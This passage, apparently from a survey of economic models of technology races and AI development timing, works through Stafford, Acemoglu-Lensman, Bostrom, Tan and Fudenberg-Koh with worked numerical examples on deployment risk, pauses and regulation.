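The paper maps these cases for δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01. Learning is therefore very slow, and even the most capable version fails harmlessly three times out of four. Setting σ₁ to 0.87 and working from the paper's rules gives a τ of about 0.11 and these results:

| Enmity | e(1 − σ₁) | Leader | Laggard | Both, when tied | Disaster risk from the gap state | Disaster risk from the tie state |
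|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.124 | Modest version | Deploys | Modest version | 44% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | Modest version | Waits | Modest version | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.17 | 0.022 | Waits | Waits | Modest version | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0% | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.95, both players in the gap state deploy at capability 1, and a coin toss decides who goes first. In any one period they cause a disaster with probability ½ × (1 + 0.87) × (0.11 + 0.01) = 0.1122, and both fail harmlessly with probability 0.87² = 0.7569. After a harmless period, neither player learns anything 98.01% of the time, and only the laggard moves up 0.99% of the time, which leads to the tie state and its risk of 0.0724. The total risk is therefore

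(0.1122 + 0.7569 × 0.0099 × 0.0724) / (1 − 0.7569 × 0.9801) ≈ 0.437

Nearly all of this comes from the laggard's crude version. That version succeeds only 2% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time, so when it ends the race, it does so with a disaster 85% of the time. The laggard uses it anyway because its own position is already almost as bad as a disaster. If the laggard always waited, its expected payoff would be −0.93. Success would raise that by 0.93, while a disaster would lower it by only 0.07.

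That is an extreme degree of hostility. With these numbers, the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.86, and it never gambles below roughly 0.75 anywhere on the paper's map. If the shared disaster is a nuclear war, few governments would consider a rival's victory nearly as bad. High enmity is easier to believe if the disaster is smaller, such as criminals stealing a cyberweapon, because enmity measures how bad defeat is relative to the disaster. The danger of falling behind has some support outside the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option.

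At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 7.24% in the tie state and 7.21% when one player leads, a small difference in the direction Proposition 2 requires. In both states, somebody keeps deploying the modest version until the race ends, and each deployment that ends it has a one-in-thirteen chance of being a disaster, so the risk is nearly the same whether one player deploys or two. The tie state is clearly more dangerous only at enmities between about 0.15 and 0.18, where a leader waits but tied players don't.

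Proposition 2 covers only part of the model. If δ₁ is high enough, tied players don't deploy at all, so a tie is perfectly safe, while a desperate laggard may still take the risk of deploying. If both accident risks are very low, the players always deploy their most capable versions, but a tie can still be safer because two players at level 2 are more likely than one to reach the safe third level before an accident happens.

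### Whether to help the laggard

A third country that took the 44% and the 7% at face value might want to help the laggard catch up. Stafford and colleagues mention this option and its opposite, helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but they warn against drawing a general rule from either. Reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better, as may rewards and penalties that dissuade both sides from deploying. They argue that their results are more useful for recognising dangerous moments than for choosing between these policies.

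Giving a laggard too little help can increase the total risk. Suppose σ₁ is 0.885 instead of 0.87, so that the laggard's crude version succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The laggard then prefers to wait even at an enmity of 0.95, and the total risk is about 8%. Raising its chance of success to 2% makes deploying the crude version attractive, and the total risk rises to 44%. A laggard that receives better equipment but not the knowledge to use it safely would be in this position.

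The same difficulty arises if spying makes it hard for states to keep secrets from one another. Hostile rivals with the same knowledge may take fewer risks than they would if one of them were behind. But spying may also give a chance to a laggard that had none, and a leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it quickly.

### Variations on the model

Both propositions still hold when accidents are private. In the version without a perfectly safe third level, Stafford and colleagues also compare gaps of one and two levels. A two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when either is low.

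With three players, one leader and two laggards are safest when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that additional players make a close race more dangerous, because each is less likely to be the first to reach the safe version. The condition for mutual waiting supports this. If n equal players all wait, each expects to lose e(n − 1)/n, so nobody is tempted by the modest version if

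δ₁ / (1 − σ₁) ≥ e(n − 1)/n

When the left side is 0.10, as in the earlier examples, two players can wait if enmity is at most 0.20, three if it is at most 0.15, and ten if it is at most about 0.11.

The 2022 paper is more tentative about what would happen if a laggard could fall so far behind that it dropped out and the race ended. It suggests that corner-cutting would be greatest when the laggard is close to giving up, since a little extra progress matters most there.

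### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's companion model of July 2022, two states do research on AI, and the leader can give knowledge to the other. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery with some fixed probability. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery by the leader has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race, so neither state knows in advance how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. After it, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser incurs a cost.

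Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state that alone has a unit of knowledge gets b from it each period, and two states that both have it get b/2 each. At the end of each period, the leader can share any part of its lead with the laggard. The laggard runs no risk of an accident with shared knowledge, because the leader has already tested it.

When the leader trades knowledge for the laggard's restraint, the gap between the two states stays constant. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one unit of older knowledge and keeps the new discovery to itself.

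Sharing a unit reduces the leader's payoff by b/2 in every later period, so it is worthwhile only because of the threat of a lasting return to racing. While the bargain lasts, only the leader does research. Its research can still cause accidents, but the expected number is half what it would be if both states did research.

One of the paper's examples shows how narrow the conditions can be. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period, each state's research has a 40% chance of a discovery, and a discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Accidents from each state's research lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. Winning is worth 1 a period and losing is worth -4. The states value each period 5% less than the one before.

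A laggard that is far behind would still do research without a bargain. Each discovery would bring it 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today. At a 40% chance of success, the laggard gains 3.42 on average from one period of research and loses 1.25, including its share of the harm from its own accidents. It accepts the bargain because it then gets nearly the same flow of knowledge without that loss. The leader refuses the bargain if it is so far ahead that it cannot lose, because it gains about 9 by withholding one unit of knowledge and loses only about 7 in the race that follows, through accidents and the knowledge that the laggard finds for itself.

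A leader with a small lead has more to fear, because the laggard might reach the breakthrough first. But the laggard also has more to gain from racing. In this example, the bargain works only when the gap is two units. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*.

Lower stakes do not help prevent a race. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the bargain at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to keep its side, whatever the gap. When ordinary discoveries have low value, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain, or accepts one that the leader will keep to avoid the laggard's accidents. When their value is very high, the two race however large the gap.

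Paying the laggard in money instead of knowledge often fails. A laggard that receives one large payment can take it and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader keeps pulling ahead, and the laggard's threat to resume the race grows weaker, so the leader pays less and less. The laggard expects this and would break the deal before the payments stopped. The leader expects that and would break it earlier still, so the deal may never begin. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough for its threat to matter. It works better than money when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is a long way off, but in some cases only money works.

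The bargain can survive even if one side cannot check on the other. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot use the results openly, and an accident would reveal the research. The laggard does better not to cheat if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or if accidents are common or severe. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one unit of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. A leader that has a run of bad luck in its research may then have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so it goes back to racing.

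### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager support their model with the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. American intelligence had judged several of the objecting states capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967 onwards. The version that the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

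Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most other states accepted because they were not close and wanted help with nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although this is partly because nuclear-armed allies protect some of the others. The case also differs from the model because the treaty restricts a technology that already existed, whereas the breakthrough in the model has not yet happened.

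The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. Swango argues that when the United States ratified it, the government had not committed to helping the states that renounced the bomb, and that it also shared technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. The exchange became more explicit after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began demanding that recipients join non-proliferation agreements.

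It is harder to establish whether the exchange reduced the danger. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the regime built around the International Atomic Energy Agency has done more harm than good. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Critics of the regime object that civilian knowledge keeps a state within reach of a bomb. The model depends on that same effect, because a leader has a lasting reason to keep sharing only if the laggard could still return to the race.

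## How long to wait when there is no rival

Whether a race is too fast depends on how long the players should wait. Two firms that release a drug now are moving too fast if another year of tests would make it safe, but perhaps not if the tests would show nothing new. The stopping rule for a lone decision-maker gave one answer, which applies when the risk falls at a known rate and deployment happens all at once. In other models, society can adopt a technology gradually, may not know whether it is dangerous at all, and may want something different from the firm that develops it.

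### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm becomes known at a random date, with hazard rate λ. Sectors using the new technology then try to go back to the old one, but a fraction η of them cannot.

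Let μ be the probability that the technology is harmful, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. It falls as time passes:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

With λ = 0.05 a year, a 20% probability falls to about 8% after twenty uneventful years, and it falls just as fast if no sector has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Under this assumption, adoption brings output but no information, and the reason to hold back is to keep sectors from getting stuck with the technology.

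Let Qₙ and Qₒ be a sector's output with the new and the old technology, gₙ and gₒ their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. After a disaster, a sector that is stuck does damage worth δ times its output. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, society should adopt the new one in a sector when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη · [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)·Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output now. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and the sector gets stuck, multiplied by what society would then lose for good. Sectors with a low δ should adopt first. The others should follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows.

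In their numerical example, δ ranges from 1 to 5, half the sectors using the technology would get stuck, and ρ is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the two start out equally productive. The rule gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has happened:

| Year | Probability that it is harmful | Share, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Share, if it grows by 3.8% a year |
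|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The first sector should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years, and the slower-growing one after about eighteen. But adoption of the faster-growing one should then take much longer to complete, because the damage grows with the technology. At a growth rate of 2.6%, the present value of permanent damage is about 70 times the first year's damage, and at 3.8% it is 500 times. Much of this difference arises because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate of 4%, so the sixty years are not a forecast. If the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

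Even without a race, firms adopt too early if others bear part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, where a firm counts only the square root of δ, every sector has switched by about year 30 or 40 instead of year 43 or 59. Gan distinguished this cause of haste from the desire for the prize.

Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be profitable for the platforms but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on using the technology would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order. Temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm would change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation.

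### Learning only by using the technology

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. Each generation lives for two periods and decides, while it is young, whether to use a risky technology. Only the young benefit, but an accident harms the old as well. If the technology is bad, each use causes an accident with probability λ, and if it is good, it never does. Let p be the probability that it is bad. An accident proves that it is, while a use without an accident lowers p to

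p′ = p(1 − λ)/(1 − pλ)

With λ = 0.2, one safe use lowers p from 50% to 44%. If nobody uses the technology, p never changes, so a society that starts out slightly too pessimistic to use it will never discover that it was harmless.

Each generation uses the technology if p is below some threshold. The young ignore both the harm that an accident would do to the old, which makes them too bold, and the value of what later generations would learn, which makes them too timid. A generation that expects the next one to use the technology anyway may use it first to get the benefit, which is a form of preemption even though there is no prize to win. A generation may also hold back because it fears that using the technology safely would encourage the next one to use it.

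If a use is worth s to the young, an accident costs each living generation 1, and society values the next period at δ times the present one, the best threshold is

(s/λ) · (δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ))

With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, Pitsuwan's formulas give:

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Best threshold | Thresholds the generations may settle on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 44% to 56% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 44% to 61% |
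| 0.98 | 78% | 44% to 62% |

An impatient society always uses the technology too readily, and a very patient one not readily enough. In between, selfish generations may settle on the best threshold, but only by coincidence. Giving the old an equal say does not help. They gain nothing from the technology, so the result is always too little use.

These figures are for accidents whose damage lasts one period. If the damage is permanent and δ is 0.9, the best threshold falls from 48% to 7%. The generations' own thresholds fall only to between 22% and 29%, because they count only the damage within their lifetimes. Preemption disappears, since a generation that causes a permanent disaster suffers from it in old age. Learning by use is a much weaker reason to go ahead when society cannot recover from an accident, and selfish generations would go ahead too readily.

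### The case for a short pause before superintelligence

In both models, waiting reduces output. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead counts the people who die in the meantime, about 170,000 a day. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

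The analysis takes a *person-affecting* view, counting only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now rather than never would then raise their life expectancy unless the launch had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

The better question is when to launch. Let m₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and k the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Maximising the expected years of life gives a rule to launch once the risk has fallen to

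p\* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If people value later years less, at a discount rate of ρ, the denominator becomes m₀ + ρ + k. Without discounting, the rule is almost the same as the earlier stopping rule, with the ordinary death rate as the loss from waiting. The earlier objection, that a disaster could harm everyone while delay harms only some people, does not apply under the person-affecting view, which treats the death of everyone as the sum of the individual deaths.

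Three of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much the answer can vary:

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 19%, or to 15% with a modest preference for the near future (discounting). If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the launch is immediate without discounting but comes after 29 years with it. At that same rate, if life after the launch would also be twice as good, the launch is immediate even with discounting. When safety improves this slowly, whether to wait depends on the assumptions about what people value.

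Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence is built. Until then, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the work, so progress should be very fast for a few months, fast for about a year and then slow. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on.

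If the risk today is 50%, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. The risk at launch is then about 20%. If developers could skip the first five years, it would be best to skip them and still pause for 1.3 years, even though the risk at launch would be higher, at about 26%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, and the paper gives plausible reasons to expect one but no measurements.

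In a version of the model where nobody knows the initial risk, a plan that depends on test results is better than a fixed launch date. The system is launched early if it keeps passing tests and late if it keeps failing them. This works only if the people in charge would delay after a failure.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into the military, computing power might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A pause by the leading developer is the least troublesome kind, since it uses up only that developer's lead and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts today's leads at a few months, much less than the 1.3 years in the example.

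### Objections to the argument

The most common complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future people. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is one part of a complicated ethics and is worth studying separately, and that he had left an analysis based on the survival of humanity for later.

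Suppose that what matters is humanity's survival, and that the only cost of waiting is a 0.1% chance each year that something else causes extinction. If the technology's risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the stopping rule gives a wait of about 38 years and a launch at a risk of just under 1%, instead of a wait of 9.4 years and a launch at a risk of 19%.

The disagreement is partly about what living people want. Jan Kulveit objected that they care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, such as their children's happiness and the world not ending. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an early launch, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out, but this answer covers only living relatives. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the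 plainest way. A critic replied that nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily to the end.

The results also depend on the assumed benefits. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would be 33% instead of 97%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its current value each year, the launch under the timing rule would then come after nearly 20 years, at a risk of about 6%.

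Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, which would mean fewer deaths during the wait. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that people might reasonably wait 50 years if they were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, an immediate fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 would lengthen the pause to 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks such a fall is unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach most people.

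The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the argument reckless. He expects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. The paper he criticizes allows for only a mild aversion to gambling, taken from health economics. In a case with 3% discounting and a better life after launch, this aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

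Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Kulveit had similarly pointed out that the patient's wishes seemed to play no part in the surgery analogy. Bostrom replied that a patient does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. But a launch, unlike surgery that a patient has chosen, would also risk the lives of everyone who had refused.

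Both critics fear that people will use the paper to justify speed in general, even though it says it implies no particular policy. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that it was plausible people would use it this way.

### A speed limit for a firm with unknown aims

Someone who knew the right speed would still have to get a developer to keep to it. The developer may care less about the harm than society does and may know more about the technology than any regulator. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works even if the regulator knows neither the developer's aims nor what the developer has learned.

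In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's society learns only by waiting and Pitsuwan's generations learn only by use. The two kinds of learning may depend on each other, for example when a side effect appears only at a large scale and after several years.

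Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm is at least as eager to deploy as society. When society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. Such a firm may feel losses less than society does, or gains more. Suppose society gains 10 if a technology is good and loses 10 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses 2. Society should deploy if the chance that the technology is good is above 50%, but the firm wants to deploy if it is above 17%. If society knew what the firm knows, the two could disagree only when the firm wanted to deploy and society would rather wait.

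A regulator facing such a firm only needs to stop it from going too fast. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows, and makes that the upper limit for the period. As time and use bring new information, it raises the limit, or leaves it unchanged if the news is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit*.

In the example, suppose the regulator thinks the technology is 60% likely to be good and lets the firm deploy. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it deploys, and society's expected gain is 2. If the firm knows the truth, it deploys only if the technology is good, and the expected gain is 6. The firm's extra knowledge can only help society. This is harder to prove over many periods, because a firm that holds back gives up benefits now so that it can react to bad news later. Koh and Sanguanmoo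 prove that society still does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know no more than the regulator.

The guarantee can mean giving up a good technology. If the regulator thinks the technology is only 40% likely to be good, it forbids deployment. A firm that knew the truth would have deployed only a good technology, so the limit gives up an expected gain to society of 4. A regulator that knew the firm's payoffs could avoid this loss by charging 4 for permission to deploy. The firm would then deploy only if it thought the technology more than 50% likely to be good. But if the regulator was wrong about the payoffs and the firm stood to gain 20 from a good technology, the firm would pay the 4 and deploy even if it knew no more than the regulator, and society would expect to lose 2. The limit's guarantee holds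 even if the regulator does not know the firm's payoffs.

Other rules can give the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove, assuming a finite number of technology levels, that the adaptive speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never want to replace later with a clearly better rule. Under other rules, the firm might speed up or hold back to influence future policy, or the regulator might no longer have a reason to do what it announced. The results also hold if time makes the technology safer as well as better understood, for instance through safety research, even if harms are harder to fix at a larger scale.

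An upper limit works only if the firm is at least as eager as society to deploy the technology. A drug company that earns much less from a medicine than patients gain may test for too long, and Pitsuwan's generations may be too cautious to find out that a technology is safe. An upper limit would not correct either problem. The regulator must also be able to see how far the firm has scaled up and to enforce the limit. With rivals in several countries, each government would have to decide whether to enforce a limit on its own developers while developers elsewhere went ahead.

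## When a shared catastrophe restrains rivals and when it does not

A government that limits its own developers may hope that fear of a disaster will hold back developers elsewhere. Two recent models have opposite results on whether it will. In one, the players race equally hard however terrible the disaster would be, while in the other, both players stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. Shared harm cannot explain the difference, because a disaster harms every player in both models.

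### How the disaster can drop out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states, either of which could deploy artificial general intelligence at any moment. Deploying costs I. With probability π the technology is safe and worth V, of which the state that deployed (the leader) keeps a share 1 − S and the other state (the follower) gets S. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. Their expected payoffs are

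Leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

As in Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption race, fear of coming second brings the first deployment forward until leading is worth no more than following. Setting the two payoffs equal gives that point. The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − π)·D, is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

V (race) = I / ((1 − 2S)·π)

Once the technology is worth more than this, each state would rather lead than follow, whatever the size of D. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is also above

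V (break-even) = (I + (1 − π)·D) / ((1 − S)·π)

Between these two values, states deploy at an expected loss. Tan calls this range the *suicide region*.

Suppose I is 1, D is 20, the chance of a safe deployment is 80% and the follower gets nothing. The states race once V is above 1.25, but the leader breaks even only above 6.25. If V is 4, a state expects to lose 1.8 by deploying and 4 if its rival deploys instead, so it deploys. If D doubles to 40, the break-even value rises to 11.25, but the states still race once V is above 1.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of V in which states race at an expected loss, without making any state wait.

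When the follower gets nothing, a disaster of any size creates such a range. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the range exists only if D is above 2.5.

Tan assumes that safety research raises π over time according to

π = 1 − exp(−sτ)

where τ is the time spent on research and s the rate of learning. The risk 1 − π thus shrinks exponentially, as it did for the decision-maker without a rival. The next table shows the effect in the example. Its last column gives the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. That value is higher than the leader's break-even value because the states together lose 2D in a disaster.

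| Chance of a safe deployment | States race from | Leader breaks even from | Both together gain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 22 | 42 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Safety research greatly narrows the range. It also makes the states race at slightly lower values, because the leader is more likely to get its prize.

The cancellation is exact only if both states think that they are equally likely to cause a disaster. If a state believes that its own deployment is safer than its rival's by a margin d, and the follower gets nothing, it races from

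V = (I − d·D) / π

With a margin of two percentage points, the value at which the state in the example deploys falls from 1.25 to 0.75. With five points it falls to zero, so the state would deploy a worthless technology just to keep its rival from deploying. Stafford and colleagues found the same motive in a leader who wants only to avoid a disaster. In this case a worse disaster speeds up the race. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued that the firm must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Conversely, a state that thought its own deployment was five points more dangerous than its rival's (75% safe against 80%) would hold back until V reached about 2.7, and a worse disaster would make it hold back longer.

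According to Tan, a limited accident, or "warning shot", that only convinces the players that D is large does not slow the race, though many people expect it to, and it speeds the race up if each player thinks itself the safer one. An accident might also teach the players that a safe deployment is less likely than they thought. In the example, a fall in π from 80% to 50% would delay the race until V reached 2 instead of 1.25. The states would then be holding back because the prize had become less certain, and the size of the disaster would still not affect their decision.

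### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to make the disaster count again. One is a liability that falls only on the leader. Each state would have to put up a deposit B before deploying, for example in escrow, and would lose it if the deployment was unsafe. This lowers the leader's payoff by (1 − π)·B and leaves the follower's unchanged, so if the follower gets nothing,

V (race) = (I + (1 − π)·B) / π

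In the example, a deposit of 10 makes the states wait until V is 3.75. A deposit of D is enough to prevent deployment when the leader would expect a loss from it, and a deposit of 2D prevents deployment when the two states together would expect a loss.

Because nobody could collect a debt after the end of the world, Tan would have a state forfeit its deposit as soon as it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because the state is then certain to lose the deposit, 2(1 − π)·D is enough, which is 8 in the example instead of 40. But to set that amount, the regulator has to know how likely a disaster is.

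Tan concedes that no state or firm could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and expects liability to work best for accidents that the world would survive. Liability also requires an authority that can take money from either player. Two firms in the same country are subject to such an authority, but the two states in Tan's model are not.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through the windfall clauses that Bova and colleagues studied. The follower's share has to be at least

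S\* = (1 − π)·D / (I + 2(1 − π)·D)

which is 44% in the example. If D were 5 instead of 20, a third would do. As the disaster gets worse, the required share approaches one half, and with equal shares neither state wants to lead, because the leader alone pays I. Tan considers too much delay the safer mistake, since its costs are finite and recoverable. Bostrom's argument for a short pause starts from people who would die during the delay, for whom the cost is not recoverable.

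### Firms that stop when the danger outgrows the gain

In *Racing to Ruin*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Each firm's technology advances by one unit per unit of time until the firm stops, which it can do only once. A firm's profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster, λ, depends only on the more advanced firm's level, as if some unknown level would trigger the disaster. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If both stop before one occurs, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

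Let y be a firm's current profit, r the rate at which it discounts the future, and g the proportional rate at which its profit grows if it advances while its rival stands still. If both firms have stopped, the future is worth y/r to this firm. Advancing for a short time dt before stopping changes that value by

(g − λ)·dt·y/r

Continuing for a short time dt raises the firm's profit by a fraction g·dt from then on, but with probability λ·dt the firm loses everything. The profit it earns during dt just offsets the discounting. A firm whose rival stands still should therefore continue as long as g is greater than λ.

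This puts an upper bound on the race at the level where g equals λ for two exactly even firms. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it standing still, make the same comparison, and stop too. Going further would be a mistake even against a rival that stood still, and a worse one against a rival that kept advancing. So neither firm passes the bound in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

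The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Below the upper bound, the two firms cannot stop at the same moment, because either would gain by going a little further, so one must stop last. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The firm that stops last therefore has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had made no progress, so it reaches at least the lower bound.

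One of their examples is a contest for market share. Firm 1, at level x₁, gets the share

exp(γx₁) / (exp(γx₁) + exp(γx₂))

of a prize that grows as exp(βx₁). Its profit then grows at the rate β plus γ times its rival's share. The hazard at level t is λ₀·exp(κt). With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, two firms that are even have g = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the hazard reaches 0.8 at

t = ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5

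Against a rival at level 0, g is 0.3 + 1/(exp(t) + 1), which equals the hazard at about 1.9.

The next table adds the chance of a disaster on the way to each level and the level at which the firms would stop if they could agree to stop together. Gaining market share is worth nothing to them jointly, so they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, the growth rate of the prize. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a technology twice as dangerous at every level.

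| | Level reached, λ₀ = 0.2 | Chance of disaster | Level reached, λ₀ = 0.4 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms | 1.0 | 22% | 0 | 0% |
| Lower bound of the race | 1.9 | 44% | 0.9 | 37% |
| Upper bound of the race | 3.5 | 78% | 1.7 | 63% |

Doubling the technology's danger roughly halves both bounds and even lowers the total risk. If the technology were four times as dangerous, the firms would stop immediately. The shared danger therefore restrains them, but not nearly enough, since at λ₀ = 0.4 they would do best never to start. Fudenberg and Koh also compute one equilibrium for λ₀ = 0.2, in which one firm chooses when to stop first and the other responds. Both firms continue to the upper bound, because a firm that stopped earlier would lose market share while its rival went on.

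### Slow news and doubts about the rival

The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. Suppose instead that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the rival continues, takes business from the firm that stopped and keeps exposing both firms to the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a race in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b. The hazard is constant and higher than α, so firms that could see each other perfectly would stop at once. With slow news, it can be an equilibrium for both to race forever, which makes a disaster certain. This happens if the detection rate is no higher than

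rα / (λ − α + b)

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, b = 0.25 and λ = 1, the limit is 1/15. At that rate, the news has only a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. This is enough to make stopping as good as racing, because a firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit if both stop, and only about 1.2 times if both race. A higher hazard lowers the limit. If λ is 2, news that takes 35 units of time to arrive on average is fast enough.

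In this example, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if news travels faster than the limit. They may still stop late, because each prefers to stop second. A firm that waits to hear that its rival has stopped gets a little further ahead but endangers both. This advantage shrinks as news travels faster. Under some further conditions, the expected distance the race goes past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

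A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, even when stopping would be in the rival's interest. The July 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin* uses *trust* to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational. It assumes that each firm is rational with the same probability p and otherwise races forever.

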